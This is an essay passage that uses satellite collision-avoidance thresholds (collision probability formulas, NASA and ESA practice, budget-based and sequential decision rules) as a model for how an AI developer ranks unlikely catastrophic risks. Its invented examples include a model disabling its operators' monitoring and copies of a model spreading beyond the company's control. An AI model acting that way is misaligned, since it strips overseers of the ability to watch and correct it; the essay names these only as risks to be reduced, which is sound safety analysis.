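# Action thresholds under a finite safety budget: satellite collision avoidance as a model for low-probability AI catastrophe risks

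## How satellite operators decide whether to move

An action threshold is the probability above which a decision-maker acts against a danger. Tracking services notify satellite operators of many close approaches between their satellites and other objects in orbit, nearly all of which pass harmlessly. Operators routinely calculate the chance of a collision and move the satellite only if that chance exceeds their action threshold. They limit moves partly because each one uses propellant, and a satellite normally has only what it carried at launch.

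A company that develops advanced AI must similarly decide whether to leave some catastrophic risks alone because they are improbable. Its systems could cause severe harm in various specific ways, called failure modes. For example, a model might give a terrorist group the missing steps for making a biological weapon, or it might disable the monitoring that its operators depend on. The company can work against each failure mode, but this takes safety effort (staff time, computing power, money and delay), which is limited.

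Whether a risk justifies action depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability. Expected loss is the two multiplied together. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a satellite worth 300 million dollars is an expected loss of 300 dollars, and few operators would switch off their instruments for an afternoon to save that. The same chance of a disaster that kills a billion people is an expected loss of a thousand lives.

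NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) wrote their rules for spacecraft and do not draw a parallel with AI. How far the analogy holds depends on the details of the satellite decision.

### Screening and tracking

A conjunction is a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit. Avoiding dangerous conjunctions became common practice after 2009, when the working satellite Iridium 33 hit the dead Russian satellite Cosmos 2251. The collision added more than 3,000 fragments to the debris tracked in orbit, according to ESA's *Collision avoidance* (2021), a case study for the United Nations.

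The August revision of NASA's handbook of best practices for collision avoidance (NASA, 2026) divides the work into three steps. Screening finds the conjunctions. Risk assessment establishes how likely a collision is and how much damage it would do. Mitigation, usually a manoeuvre, lowers the risk. For NASA's uncrewed satellites in Earth orbit, analysts at a US Space Force base do the screening, a NASA team assesses the risk for about 80 spacecraft, and each mission's operators decide whether to move (Newman, 2026, *Conjunction Assessment Requirements for NASA Spacecraft*).

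Screening starts from the US military's catalogue of orbiting objects, which it maintains with radars and telescopes. In low orbits the catalogue includes objects down to about 10 centimetres across. *CAMmary* (Pavanello, De Maria and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods for designing manoeuvres, cites ESA estimates of roughly 35,000 objects above that size and about 900,000 between one and ten centimetres. The smaller objects are hard to detect but still large enough to threaten a working satellite. An action threshold can therefore address only part of the danger, because operators cannot dodge objects that are not tracked.

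For a satellite in low orbit, the operator submits a predicted path covering the next seven days, including any planned manoeuvres. The screeners move an imaginary ellipsoid along that path and flag every catalogued object that enters it. NASA recommends doing this at least once a day, and three times a day for satellites that dip below 500 kilometres, where atmospheric drag is stronger. The ellipsoid usually extends well beyond the distance at which two objects endanger each other, so it also shows other nearby objects, which helps if the satellite later has to move.

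Each flagged approach produces a standard message with the time of closest approach, the predicted position and velocity of both objects, and the uncertainty in those predictions. Pavanello and colleagues stress that these messages are proximity alerts, and that judging whether a collision is likely takes further analysis. The US squadrons that send the messages leave that analysis to operators, who must do it themselves or hire someone.

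Most alerts do not lead to a maneuver. According to NASA's *Step 2*, a public guide to risk assessment, a collision probability above 1 in 10 million merits attention, and one above 1 in 10,000 requires mitigation. In the thousandfold range between these levels, analysts monitor the risk without moving the satellite. ESA reports a similar pattern for its Sentinel Earth-observation satellites. About once a month per satellite, the collision probability gets high enough that analysts inform the flight control team, but each satellite moves only about once every four months.

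The time in between is mostly spent on more tracking. New observations narrow down where the two objects will be, and in most cases the risk falls before their closest approach. If an object has too few observations, the screeners can raise its priority or assign more sensors to it, though weather, equipment faults and military needs may limit this. Analysts also check whether the data are good enough to act on. One warning sign is a prediction period longer than the period of observations it is based on. NASA generally considers such data an inadequate basis for a manoeuvre, because moving on a bad prediction could bring the objects closer together.

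### The probability of collision

Operators compare the probability of collision, or Pc, with the threshold. Pc is the chance that the true miss distance will be smaller than the combined radius of the two objects, given the uncertainty in their positions.

Objects in low orbit typically pass each other at around 10 kilometres per second, so the encounter is brief and their relative path is nearly a straight line. Analysts take the plane at right angles to that line at the moment of closest approach, and place one object at its centre and the other at its predicted position. Around the predicted position they draw a bell-shaped probability distribution, which represents the combined uncertainty about where both objects are. They also treat each object as a sphere, so the two collide if their centres come closer than the sum of the radii. On the plane, this happens if the second object's true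 position relative to the first lies inside a disc of that combined radius around the centre. Pc is the share of the probability distribution that falls on the disc.

An exact answer requires an integral over the disc. If the cloud is much wider than the disc, however, its density hardly varies from one side of the disc to the other, and multiplying the density at the centre by the disc's area is good enough. Haufe, Turco and colleagues (2026), in *Aerodynamic Collision Avoidance Manoeuvres in Very Low Earth Orbit*, use this shortcut, which the aerospace engineers Alfriend and Akella introduced. When the uncertainty is the same in both directions of the plane, it reduces to:

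Pc ≈ R²/(2σ²) · exp(−d²/(2σ²))

R is the combined radius of the two objects, d is the predicted miss distance, and σ is the standard deviation of the relative position, which measures how wide the cloud is in each direction. The first factor measures the target's size relative to the cloud's. The second, an exponential, equals 1 for a predicted direct hit and falls quickly towards zero once d exceeds a few multiples of σ.

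Suppose R is 10 metres, σ is 200 metres and d is 400 metres. Pc is then about 1.7 in 10,000, just above NASA's threshold. If further tracking halves σ to 100 metres and leaves d unchanged, Pc falls to about 1.7 in a million and the operator does not need to move the satellite. If the tracking instead halves σ and revises the predicted miss, d, to 100 metres, Pc rises to about 3 in 1,000. The satellite's actual path is the same in all three cases, so Pc changes only because the operator's knowledge does. Pc can also be low because σ is very large and the cloud is thin everywhere, an effect called probability dilution.

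Real clouds are rarely round. Position errors are usually largest along the direction of flight, especially in low orbits where drag is hard to predict, and the general version of the formula allows for a stretched and tilted cloud. Pavanello and colleagues note that the shortcut also requires the uncertainty to be at least ten times the combined radius. Haufe and colleagues find that it diverges from more accurate methods when the risk is high, so they check their final results with one of those. The wider model assumes bell-shaped errors, independent errors for the two objects and no uncertainty about velocity. NASA accepts the two-dimensional calculation in most cases but is validating a three-dimensional one for encounters that break these assumptions. Pc therefore depends on a model, even in a field with radars, a catalogue and decades of practice.

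### Committing to a manoeuvre

Operators have to decide whether to move before they can be certain that a collision will happen. NASA defines the commitment point as the last moment when an operator can decide to move and still have time to do so before the closest approach. *Risk reduction and collision risk thresholds for missions operated at ESA* (Merz, Bastida Virgili and Braun, 2019) puts this point at about one day before the closest approach for most of the agency's recent missions. The first warning usually comes one or two days before the commitment point, and there is often a final chance to cancel the manoeuvre. Operators need the lead time to prepare commands, wait for contact with a ground station and turn the satellite to the right attitude, and they need more if nobody is on shift at the weekend.

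An early manoeuvre can be small because its effect on the satellite's position grows with time. A late manoeuvre has to be larger, but waiting gives the operator a better chance of learning that none is needed. Merz and colleagues calculated how the age of tracking data affects a large satellite in a polar orbit at about 600 kilometres, with an action threshold of 1 in 10,000. If the latest data are half a day old at the closest approach, 1.7 manoeuvres a year remove more than 98 per cent of the collision risk from tracked objects. If the data are two days old, the satellite needs three manoeuvres a year, which remove only 95 per cent of that risk. NASA offers no formula for choosing between early and late action, and observes that staffing and the disruption from a large manoeuvre often decide it. *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions* (2025) proposes automating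 the choice with a model that weighs the propellant used in an average event against the risk of collision.

NASA recommends acting if Pc is still above 1 in 10,000 at the commitment point. AIAA's *Orbital Safety Best Practices for Satellite Operators* (2026), signed by Amazon Leo, Eutelsat, Iridium and SpaceX, uses the same threshold. The signatories justify it as an acceptable balance between reducing risk and keeping false alarms to a tolerable rate. This balance is very cautious, because if Pc is accurate, 9,999 out of 10,000 moves made exactly at the threshold will be unnecessary.

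Merz and colleagues call a threshold of 1 in 10,000 a "quasi-standard" and suspect that many operators apply it without scrutiny. According to NASA, the right threshold depends on the operator's tolerance for risk and on how many conjunctions it can mitigate, and a more cautious mission may choose 1 in 100,000. Some operators, including SpaceX, use a threshold lower than 1 in 10,000.

The threshold also leaves out the size of the loss. NASA explains that operators have long presumed any collision to be a catastrophe for the satellite, so they calculated only its likelihood. This is reasonable as long as every collision causes about the same loss, because ranking events by probability then gives the same order as ranking them by expected loss. It works less well when the loss includes debris, since some collisions produce a handful of fragments and others thousands. For operators who face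 more conjunctions than they can handle, NASA suggests a threshold ten times more lenient for collisions that would produce little debris, perhaps fewer than 50 pieces. AIAA instead asks operators to consider acting at a stricter threshold of 1 in 100,000 when a collision would probably produce more than 50 pieces.

The manoeuvre is usually a short thruster burn. *ESA's Collision Avoidance System at ESOC* (Schaus, Weber and colleagues, 2025) describes software that plots Pc against the size of a burn made half an orbit before the encounter, either with or against the direction of flight. NASA says the manoeuvre should bring Pc at least 1.5 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 32) below the threshold of 1 in 10,000, to about 3.2 in a million. The figure comes from a 2019 study by Hall, which found that reducing Pc further does progressively less to lower the satellite's lifetime risk. Haufe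 and colleagues report that ESA has a stricter requirement of less than 1 in a million. In the first example above, where σ is 200 metres, meeting NASA's target would mean widening the predicted miss from 400 metres to about 690.

Before the burn, the operator sends the new path back for screening against the full catalogue. NASA wants the manoeuvre not to raise the collision probability of any other conjunction above 1 in 10,000, and AIAA describes a typical check as covering the 48 hours after the original encounter. If the other object is a working satellite, the two operators also have to agree which will move, because two manoeuvres planned separately could steer the satellites into each other.

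### What a manoeuvre costs

The most obvious drawback of moving is that it uses fuel. ESA's *Dodging debris to keep satellites safe* (2021) points out that each manoeuvre therefore shortens the mission, and the German Aerospace Center's *Collision avoidance* gives the same warning about excessive manoeuvres. A satellite without thrusters can change course by turning its surfaces against the thin air, as Haufe and colleagues propose for very low orbits, but the extra drag makes it lose altitude sooner.

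Each manoeuvre uses little fuel, though, and ESA considers lost operating time the bigger problem. It describes cases in which a fifteen-second burn interrupted the spacecraft's operation for eight hours, during which scientists and other users received no data.

Collision avoidance also takes staff time. ESA keeps experts available around the clock, and designing a manoeuvre still involves several manual checks. This approach does not scale well to fleets like Starlink, whose satellites made 144,404 avoidance manoeuvres between November 2024 and May 2025, according to DLR. SpaceX automates its decisions, but many other organisations still rely on analysts who are on call day and night, because a wrong decision could mean losing a satellite.

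A manoeuvre to avoid one conjunction can also raise the risk of another. Schaus and colleagues report cases in which this pushed a later conjunction above the threshold. Analysts then had to redesign the manoeuvre by hand, sometimes repeatedly, until no conjunction remained above the threshold. The team wants to replace this procedure with one that plans for several conjunctions at once.

These costs suggest that operators do not ration manoeuvres simply to save propellant. Merz and colleagues write that for missions run from ESA's operations centre the number of manoeuvres is "typically not a hard constraint". *Preparing for the Next Carrington* (2026), a simulation study of satellites in extreme space weather, reports that many modern satellites in low orbits carry enough propellant to last beyond their working lives, and that fuel limits matter more in higher orbits, where missions run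 longer.

This is partly because engineers plan for avoidance before launch. NASA advises mission designers to estimate how many manoeuvres a satellite will need over its lifetime and how much propellant they will use, and to consider both when choosing an orbit. A budget sized for the expected number of manoeuvres will seldom run short unless conditions change. Merz and colleagues limited their remark to the debris environment of the time. They expected a new American radar to enlarge the catalogue roughly tenfold, after which keeping the old thresholds would have required more manoeuvres than many missions could manage. They also acknowledged that an operator could derive the threshold from a fixed number of manoeuvres or a fixed amount of propellant.

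Satellite operators therefore have limited resources, but in low orbits, avoiding collisions tends to interrupt service and overwork analysts well before it uses up the fuel. This makes the satellite case somewhat closer to AI development, where safety work also largely takes up people's time and delays projects.

### The satellite terms and their AI counterparts

The table pairs the parts of the satellite decision with their nearest equivalents for an AI developer. Three of these matches are open to serious doubt, and each has a question in the last column.

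| Satellite operations | AI development | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction, with its calculated Pc | Failure mode, with an estimated probability of catastrophe | Can anyone estimate the probability well enough to compare it with a threshold? |
| Action threshold | Probability above which the developer works on a failure mode | |
| Manoeuvre | Measure that makes a failure mode less likely | |
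| Propellant | Safety effort | Does spending it on one danger use it up for the others? |
| Collision | Catastrophe | Can anyone recover from the loss, and does it fall on the one who decides? |

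## First view: let the budget set the threshold

An operator can let its budget set the action threshold. It starts with the risks where each unit of the budget averts the most expected loss, and continues down the list until the budget runs out. The threshold is where it stops, so nobody has to decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable.

The case for this view is that shifting effort from where it averts little risk to where it would avert more lowers the total risk without requiring more effort. Suppose a satellite has propellant for one more manoeuvre and will face two conjunctions, one with a Pc of 1 in 1,000 and the other with a Pc of 1 in 100,000. If the operator manoeuvres only for the less likely collision, the satellite carries about a hundred times as much risk as it would if the operator manoeuvred only for the more likely one. Health services reason the same way when they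 compare treatments by the cost of each additional year of healthy life.

When the budget can't cover every known danger, some will go untreated whether or not we rank them. If we refuse to rank them because it can seem callous to leave a known danger alone, the untreated ones will be those that happened to come up last.

Merz and colleagues write that when manoeuvres or propellant are limited, avoiding the conjunctions above the resulting threshold is the most efficient way to reduce risk. Their example of a large satellite with tracking data half a day old shows how quickly the benefit of extra manoeuvres falls. The usual threshold of 1 in 10,000 required 1.7 manoeuvres a year and removed just over 98 per cent of the risk from tracked objects. A threshold of 5 in 10,000 required 0.8 a year and removed 95 per cent. The extra 0.9 manoeuvres removed about three more percentage points, roughly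 a thirtieth as much per manoeuvre as the first 0.8. An operator with a better use for those extra manoeuvres should choose the looser threshold.

### The formula

Let p be the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. A protective measure costs c units of the limited budget and removes a fraction r of the risk, so it averts an expected loss of p·r·L. Against this the operator has to set whatever else the budget could have bought. The shadow price, λ, is the value of the best use given up when the operator spends one more unit. The measure is worth taking if

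p·r·L ≥ λ·c

Dividing both sides by r·L gives the action threshold, p*:

p* = λc/(rL)

The threshold rises when a measure uses more of the budget or the budget is scarcer, and falls when the loss is larger or the measure works better. L and λ have to use the same unit of value, which could be money, lives or years of satellite service.

To find λ, the operator ranks all the available measures by p·r·L/c, the expected loss averted per unit of budget, and adopts them from the highest ratio down until the budget runs out. The ratio at that point is λ. A larger budget covers measures further down the list, where the ratios are lower, so λ and every threshold fall.

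### An example with propellant

Suppose a satellite burns 5 kilograms of propellant a year to hold its orbit and has 50 kilograms left, enough for ten years. A manoeuvre uses 4.7 grams and removes 97 per cent of the risk, so r = 0.97. The 97 per cent figure matches NASA's advice to cut Pc by a factor of about 32. Suppose also that the mission ends when the propellant runs out, and that a collision would end it at once.

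Each kilogram buys 0.2 years of service, which is the shadow price. The manoeuvre costs 0.2 × 0.0047 = 0.00094 years, or about eight hours, and the loss from a collision is ten years. The threshold is

p* = 0.00094/(0.97 × 10) ≈ 0.000097

or about 1 in 10,000. When only one year of propellant remains, the same calculation gives about 1 in 1,000. A gram of propellant still buys as much service as before, but a collision would now destroy only a tenth as much.

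The calculated threshold matches the industry's usual one by coincidence. Yearly consumption cancels out, so the threshold equals the fraction of the remaining propellant that one manoeuvre burns, divided by r. It would be 1 in 1,000 with 5 kilograms of propellant remaining and 1 in 100,000 with 500 kilograms.

A burn can use up working time as well as propellant. ESA has described burns that interrupted a spacecraft's work for eight hours, and the propellant in this example is also worth eight hours of work. Counting both raises the threshold to about 1.9 in 10,000. If the satellite would wear out before its tank emptied, as many modern ones in low orbits do, the shadow price of propellant would be zero, and the lost working time alone would bring the threshold back to about 1 in 10,000. Debris from a collision also threatens other satellites, and an operator who valued that harm at another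 ten years of lost service would halve the threshold.

At least one organisation makes a calculation of this kind. *Numerical and Analytical Solutions to Rapid Collision Avoidance Maneuvers* (Reiter, 2016) reports that The Aerospace Corporation, which supports American national security satellites, weighs Pc against the propellant a manoeuvre would use and the working life the satellite would lose as a result. It can then base the threshold on the satellite's value.

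The same trade-off applies to how far to reduce a risk once the operator has decided to act. *Trading spacecraft propellant use and mission performance* (Reiter and Spencer, 2016) considers emergencies in which a fresh cloud of debris leaves almost no time to plan. It varies the collision probability that the operator aims for and calculates how much fuel each level requires and how much mission performance is lost. In his thesis, Reiter found that with less than about 20 minutes' warning it was best to lower the probability as far as the fuel allowed. With more warning, it became worth limiting the time that the satellite spent away from its proper orbit. These answers depend on the weights given to fuel, time and risk, so the analyst has to use judgement in choosing the weights instead of the threshold.

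### Keeping a manoeuvre for later

The formula assumes that the operator can see all the dangers at once and rank them. But conjunctions arrive one at a time, and the operator has to decide about each before knowing how bad the later ones will be. Moving now uses up a manoeuvre that the operator could have saved for later, so the threshold equals the value of keeping that manoeuvre.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that each conjunction has a 10% chance of having a Pc of 1 in 1,000, a 30% chance of 1 in 10,000, and a 60% chance of 1 in 100,000. The satellite has one manoeuvre left. Using it removes all the risk from one conjunction, and it has no value if it is still unused at the end.

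If no more conjunctions will come, the threshold is zero and the operator should use the manoeuvre on whatever is at hand. If one more will come, keeping the manoeuvre is worth the average Pc of a conjunction:

0.1 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.0001 + 0.6 × 0.00001 = 0.000136

If two more will come, the operator knows that at the next one the threshold will be 0.000136, which only a Pc of 1 in 1,000 exceeds. There is a 0.1 chance of that. Otherwise the operator holds on and still has a manoeuvre worth 0.000136:

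0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.000136 ≈ 0.000222

The same step gives 0.000300 with three conjunctions still to come. In general, V(n) is the value of one manoeuvre with n conjunctions ahead, and X is the Pc of the next one. Then V(0) = 0, and V(n) is the average of the larger of X and V(n−1).

A conjunction with a collision probability of 1 in 10,000 is therefore worth using the last manoeuvre on only if no others follow. An operator who applied a fixed threshold of 1 in 10,000 would often have used the manoeuvre before a conjunction ten times as dangerous arrived. Over four conjunctions, the fixed threshold reduces the collision probability by 2.8 in 10,000 on average. The sequential rule reduces it by 3.7 in 10,000, about 31 per cent more, with the same single manoeuvre.

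*A Sequential Stochastic Assignment Problem* (Derman, Lieberman and Ross, 1972) gives the general solution. In its model, jobs with random values arrive one by one, and there are as many workers as jobs. The workers differ in ability, and each can do only one job. If a worker with success probability p takes a job worth x, the expected reward is px. The best policy divides the possible job values into intervals, one per remaining worker. A job in the highest interval goes to the best remaining worker, a job in the next interval goes to the second best, and so on. The intervals depend on the number of jobs left and the distribution of job values, but not on the workers' abilities.

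In the satellite problem, a manoeuvre corresponds to a worker who always succeeds, and staying put to a worker who always fails. The intervals do not depend on how many workers of each kind there are, so one calculation gives the thresholds for every budget size. The table shows these thresholds for the invented satellite, in units of 1 in 10,000.

| Conjunctions still to come | Threshold with one manoeuvre left | Threshold with two manoeuvres left |
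|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.36 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.22 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.82 |

With three conjunctions still to come, having fuel for one extra manoeuvre lowers the threshold from 3.00 to 0.82 in 10,000, so a conjunction with a 1 in 10,000 chance of collision becomes worth avoiding.

In this example the threshold falls to zero near the end, whereas in the propellant example it rose tenfold, because the leftovers differ in value. A spare manoeuvre is useless when no conjunctions lie ahead, so its shadow price falls to zero. Spare propellant can keep the satellite working a little longer, so its shadow price holds steady while the loss from a collision shrinks. *The Dynamic and Stochastic Knapsack Problem* (Kleywegt and Papastavrou, 1998) covers both cases. In its model, items arrive at random times, each with a reward and a demand on a limited resource, and whatever remains of the resource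 at the end can have a value of its own. An operator who has set aside the propellant for disposal and cannot use the rest to extend the mission should use it more freely as the end approaches, while one who can extend the mission with it should use it more sparingly.

Operators also don't know how many conjunctions lie ahead. Nakai (1985), in *Optimal Assignment for a Random Sequence with an Unknown Number of Jobs*, showed that when the number of jobs is unknown, the best policy depends on both the current job and what is known about how many remain. News that a satellite has broken up in a nearby orbit would be such information, and should make an operator more reluctant to use the last manoeuvre, even if the Pc of the current conjunction has not changed.

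### What operators do

If budgets shape thresholds, operators whose manoeuvres cost more should tolerate more risk. The evidence is a survey of the Space Data Association, a group of satellite operators who pool data about their orbits. Alfano, Oltrogge and Arona described it in *SSA positional and dimensional accuracy requirements for Space Traffic Coordination and Management* (2021) and published fuller tables in *Operators' Requirements for SSA Services* (2022). SSA stands for space situational awareness, the tracking of objects in orbit. The survey covered seven operators with 394 satellites in low orbits and 13 with 200 geostationary satellites, which orbit much higher and keep pace with the Earth's rotation.

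Operators in the survey reported the level at which a conjunction becomes "of high interest" and prompts further analysis. Among the low-orbit operators, three gave a Pc of 1 in 10,000, three gave 1 in 100,000 and one gave 1 in 100. These levels are weaker evidence than action thresholds, since the analysis may end without a manoeuvre.

The 1 in 100 threshold came from an operator whose satellites have no thrusters. They change course by turning to increase or reduce drag from the thin air, which usually means interrupting the mission, sometimes for several days. Alfano and colleagues attribute the higher threshold to this interruption. The formula also gives a higher threshold for such satellites, but not always one as high as 1 in 100. If the interruption lasts five days and removes 97 per cent of the risk, the threshold is about 1 in 700 for a satellite with ten years of service left,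 and reaches 1 in 100 when about 17 months remain. The explanation therefore fits best for satellites with little service left. It also rests on a single operator, and another operator in the survey that steers by drag flags conjunctions at 1 in 100,000.

Crowding should have a similar effect, because an operator in a busy orbit has more competing uses for each manoeuvre. The seven low-orbit levels have a median of 1 in 10,000. Only five geostationary operators gave a Pc; the median was 1 in 100,000 and the lowest was 1 in a billion. Alfano and colleagues suggest that applying geostationary thresholds in the more crowded low orbits would add a great deal of work and use considerable fuel. The groups are too small to show much more than that the pattern fits.

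Their list of what an operator might consider when choosing a threshold includes the cost of the satellite, the importance of its mission and the time needed to replace it, all of which belong in the formula's L. Staffing and the frequency of close approaches, also on the list, affect λ. But the list also includes public opinion, company culture and the fear of being shamed by competitors, so operators may have chosen their thresholds for reasons unrelated to any budget.

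The same authors had colleagues rate 12 criteria for deciding when to move, on a scale of one to ten. The simplest criteria, which need the least data, tended to use the most fuel, and the most accurate calculations of Pc used the least. Part of the waste comes from modelling a satellite as a sphere large enough to enclose it. Replacing the sphere with a box typically lowers the calculated probability by a factor of three or more. An operator can therefore make its propellant last longer by spending money on better calculations and data.

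NASA's tenfold looser threshold for low-debris collisions, meant for operators with too many conjunctions, also follows the logic of a budget. Hejduk, Laporte and colleagues (2017) explain the reasoning behind such a rule in *Consideration of Collision "Consequence" in Satellite Conjunction Assessment and Risk Analysis*. While serious conjunctions were rare, operators could treat each one as a potential catastrophe. Once the catalogue grew too large for them to act on every one, they would benefit from knowing which collisions would do the most damage.

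The amount of debris can differ sharply between similar collisions. Both objects break up completely if the kinetic energy of the lighter one exceeds 40,000 joules per kilogram of the heavier one. Hejduk and colleagues calculate that a one-kilogram fragment hitting a three-tonne satellite just below that limit produces about 100 pieces. A slightly faster impact produces several thousand.

In the formula, a loss one-tenth the size gives a threshold ten times as high. But the operator probably loses the satellite in either case, so a factor of ten makes sense only if the debris from a large collision does about nine times as much harm as the loss of the satellite. NASA chose ten because it is in line with other situations in which it considers a looser threshold justified, not because of any such estimate. It also allows the looser threshold only for operators who are short of capacity, and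 keeps the threshold for other conjunctions at 1 in 10,000. Under the formula, the size of the loss would affect the threshold whether or not the operator was short of capacity, and a shortage would raise all the thresholds.

NASA's handbook defines risk as the product of likelihood and consequence, but Hejduk and colleagues observe that most modern risk assessment methods consider the two together without simply multiplying them.

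### Moving early or waiting

A budget can also affect the choice between moving early, which saves propellant, and waiting for better data. In *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions*, Ferrara and colleagues trained software to make this choice.

Their model divides the week before a conjunction into 21 steps of about eight hours. At each step the software either starts a manoeuvre or waits, based on the predicted miss distance and the uncertainty in the debris's position along its path. It incurs one penalty for the propellant it uses and another if Pc is still above the threshold at the end. In the standard version these penalties have weights of 25 and 75 per cent. The researchers fitted the model to an ESA dataset of 161,124 messages about 11,155 conjunctions, about 3 per cent of them high-risk. They trained a small neural network by trial and error on synthetic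 conjunctions, then compared it with a policy of always waiting until 24 hours before the closest approach. Both policies controlled a simulated 300-kilogram satellite with chemical thrusters.

| Test data | Policy | Total propellant | Average per manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Trained | 0.7 kg | 2.2 g |
| Synthetic | Wait until 24 hours before | 1.1 kg | 4.7 g |
| Historical | Trained | 0.7 kg | 3.1 g |
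| Historical | Wait until 24 hours before | 0.6 kg | 4.7 g |

On synthetic conjunctions, the trained policy saved propellant both in total and per manoeuvre. On historical ones, it still used less per manoeuvre but more in total. Dividing the totals by the averages suggests that it manoeuvred about 230 times, against about 130 for the policy of waiting. An operator with a fixed tank needs to limit total use, so the early manoeuvres were not worthwhile on the historical data.

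The results on safety are mixed too. According to the paper's summary, the trained policy protected against collision at least as well as the waiting policy. But when Ferrara and colleagues varied the weight on propellant, the trained policy moved the satellite less often than the waiting policy in high-risk cases and more often in low-risk ones. Its behaviour was fairly stable up to a weight of 50 per cent and deteriorated beyond that. At 100 per cent it never moved the satellite, because collisions no longer counted and staying put saves the most propellant.

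The model also leaves out lost service. It assumes that a satellite can stay away from its working orbit for long periods, as a spare in a large constellation might. If a satellite has to stop working to move, the service lost during 100 additional manoeuvres could matter far more than the propellant used.

### Ranking the failure modes of an AI system

The rule also applies to an AI developer who cannot work on every failure mode. The developer estimates p, L, r and c for each one, ranks them by expected loss averted per unit of safety effort, and works down the list. The table applies this method to four failure modes, using invented figures. L is in deaths and c is in staff-months. The last column gives each failure mode's threshold at a shadow price of 0.4 deaths averted per staff-month.

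| Failure mode | p | L | r | c | Expected deaths averted per staff-month | Threshold, p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplies the missing steps for a biological weapon | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.5 | 40 | 1.25 | 1 in 3,125 |
| Model disables its operators' monitoring | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.5 | 1 in 12,500 |
| Model helps criminals to shut down a power grid | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.6 | 20 | 0.3 | 1 in 75 |
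| Copies of the model spread beyond the company's control | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.01 | 1 in 25,000 |

A developer with 100 staff-months would work on reducing the risks of a biological weapon and a loss of monitoring. It would postpone work on the power grid, although an attack on the grid is ten times as likely as the weapon and a hundred times as likely as the loss of monitoring. The shadow price is between 0.3, the return on the best project left out, and 0.5, the return on the worst project included.

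The thresholds run from 1 in 75 to 1 in 25,000. Satellite operators can use a single threshold because most of their manoeuvres use about the same share of the budget and most collisions would lose them the same satellite. AI failure modes differ by orders of magnitude in the harm they could do and in how hard they are to prevent. A developer who copied the satellite operators by ignoring every risk below, say, 1 in 1,000 would work on the power grid and neglect the monitoring, even though by these figures the monitoring would save more lives for the same effort. Developers can borrow the satellite operators' method for deriving a threshold, but not the threshold itself.

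Without a ranking, a safety team is likely to favor risks that are vivid, recently in the news or appealing to its researchers. Ranking requires the team to write down rough figures, which others can then dispute. Someone who thinks the power grid deserves priority has to argue that the loss would be larger than 1,000 deaths, that the probability is higher or that the work is cheaper.

The sequential rule has a counterpart in AI safety. Failure modes are discovered over time, as developers build more capable models and outsiders find new ways to misuse them. A developer who commits the whole safety team to the first problem that crosses a threshold may have nobody free for a worse one three months later. It makes sense to hold some capacity in reserve, and to hold more if upcoming models are likely to bring many new problems. The number of future problems is unknown, as in Nakai's version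 of the assignment problem.

If safety staff have a fixed period before a model's release and cannot save unused time for later, the value of holding them back disappears as the date approaches, and they should take on problems they would have passed over earlier. A satellite operator with a spare manoeuvre and no more conjunctions to come is in a similar position. But one argument for raising a satellite's threshold late in its life is that a satellite with a year of propellant left has less to lose than a new one. That argument does not apply to a release, because the model still has its whole period of use ahead of it.

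Developers should also put some safety effort into finding out which failure modes matter. Satellite operators request more tracking before they commit to a manoeuvre, and a developer can test a model before committing to a safeguard that takes many staff-months. In the table, reducing the chance that the model disables its monitoring takes 60 staff-months. If five staff-months of testing showed that the probability was 1 in a million, the developer could move most of that effort to the power grid and other problems. Testing could also show that the danger was greater than expected and that 60 staff-months were too few.

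### What the rule takes for granted

The ranking depends on accurate probabilities. If the true chance of the model disabling its monitoring is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the return on that work falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and it ranks below the power grid. Satellite operators also depend heavily on accurate data. For a satellite near 800 kilometres, Merz and colleagues found that a few manoeuvres a year could remove almost all the risk from tracked objects when the catalogue was accurate. With a less accurate catalogue, the operator had to choose between a prohibitive number of manoeuvres and removing less than half the risk. Probability estimates for AI failures are far rougher. The ranking also tends to favour failure modes whose probability the developer has overestimated, because an overestimate raises the calculated return.

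The rule assumes that each measure draws separately on the budget and reduces a separate risk, so the developer can assess measures one by one. Some protections cover many failure modes at once, and assessing them against a single danger would understate their value. Even when the measures are separate, the rule can fail because many of them can't be done in part. Suppose a team has ten staff-months. One project takes six and averts 12 expected deaths, and two others take five each and avert nine each. The six-month project has the best return, but starting with it leaves too little time for either of the others. The two five-month projects together avert 18 deaths. *The dynamic and stochastic knapsack problem with deadlines*, a study of how to fill a limited capacity with items of random size and value, reports that the best decision rules can behave in surprising ways. A simple threshold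 works best when each measure uses only a small part of the budget, as 4.7 grams of fuel does in a tank of 50 kilograms.

The loss must also be finite. As L grows, p* shrinks towards zero, so if the loss were infinite, no probability would be low enough to ignore.

A more awkward problem is that an AI developer sets its own safety budget, whereas a satellite's tank is the same size whatever its operator thinks about risk. Suppose the company in the table cuts its safety budget from 100 staff-months to 40. The smaller budget covers only the work on biological weapons, the shadow price rises above 0.5, and the danger to the company's monitoring falls below the new threshold. The danger itself hasn't changed, but cutting the budget has made it count as negligible, and the company can still claim to be using every staff-month where it does the most good.

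A company with no fixed safety budget would have to compare safety work with everything else it does. Suppose a staff-month costs 30,000 dollars and the company values a life at 5 million. The power-grid work averts 0.3 expected deaths per staff-month, which is worth 1.5 million dollars, or 50 times its cost. Even the work on stray copies of the model, at the bottom of the list, averts 50,000 dollars of harm per staff-month, more than it costs. A budget of 100 staff-months excludes both. A developer can use the ranking to divide a given amount of safety effort, but the amount has to be set another way, such as by a limit on the total risk the developer may leave in place.

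## Second view: fix the tolerable total risk, then size the budget

An operator can also start by deciding how large a chance of collision it will accept over a satellite's whole life. It then finds the action threshold that keeps the satellite within that limit and provides the propellant and staff the threshold requires. If the budget is too small, the operator has to enlarge it or change the mission. Similarly, engineers calculate how much steel a bridge needs to carry its traffic, and a shortage of steel doesn't justify building a weaker one.

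A satellite's owner wants it to survive, and that depends on the total risk from all its conjunctions. A threshold governs one decision at a time, so the total can grow without any single decision looking worse than before. This can happen because the orbit fills up, the mission runs longer than planned or the company launches more satellites. A budget doesn't control the total either, because it only limits what the operator can do to reduce the risk, which may be much less than the danger requires.

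### How small risks add up

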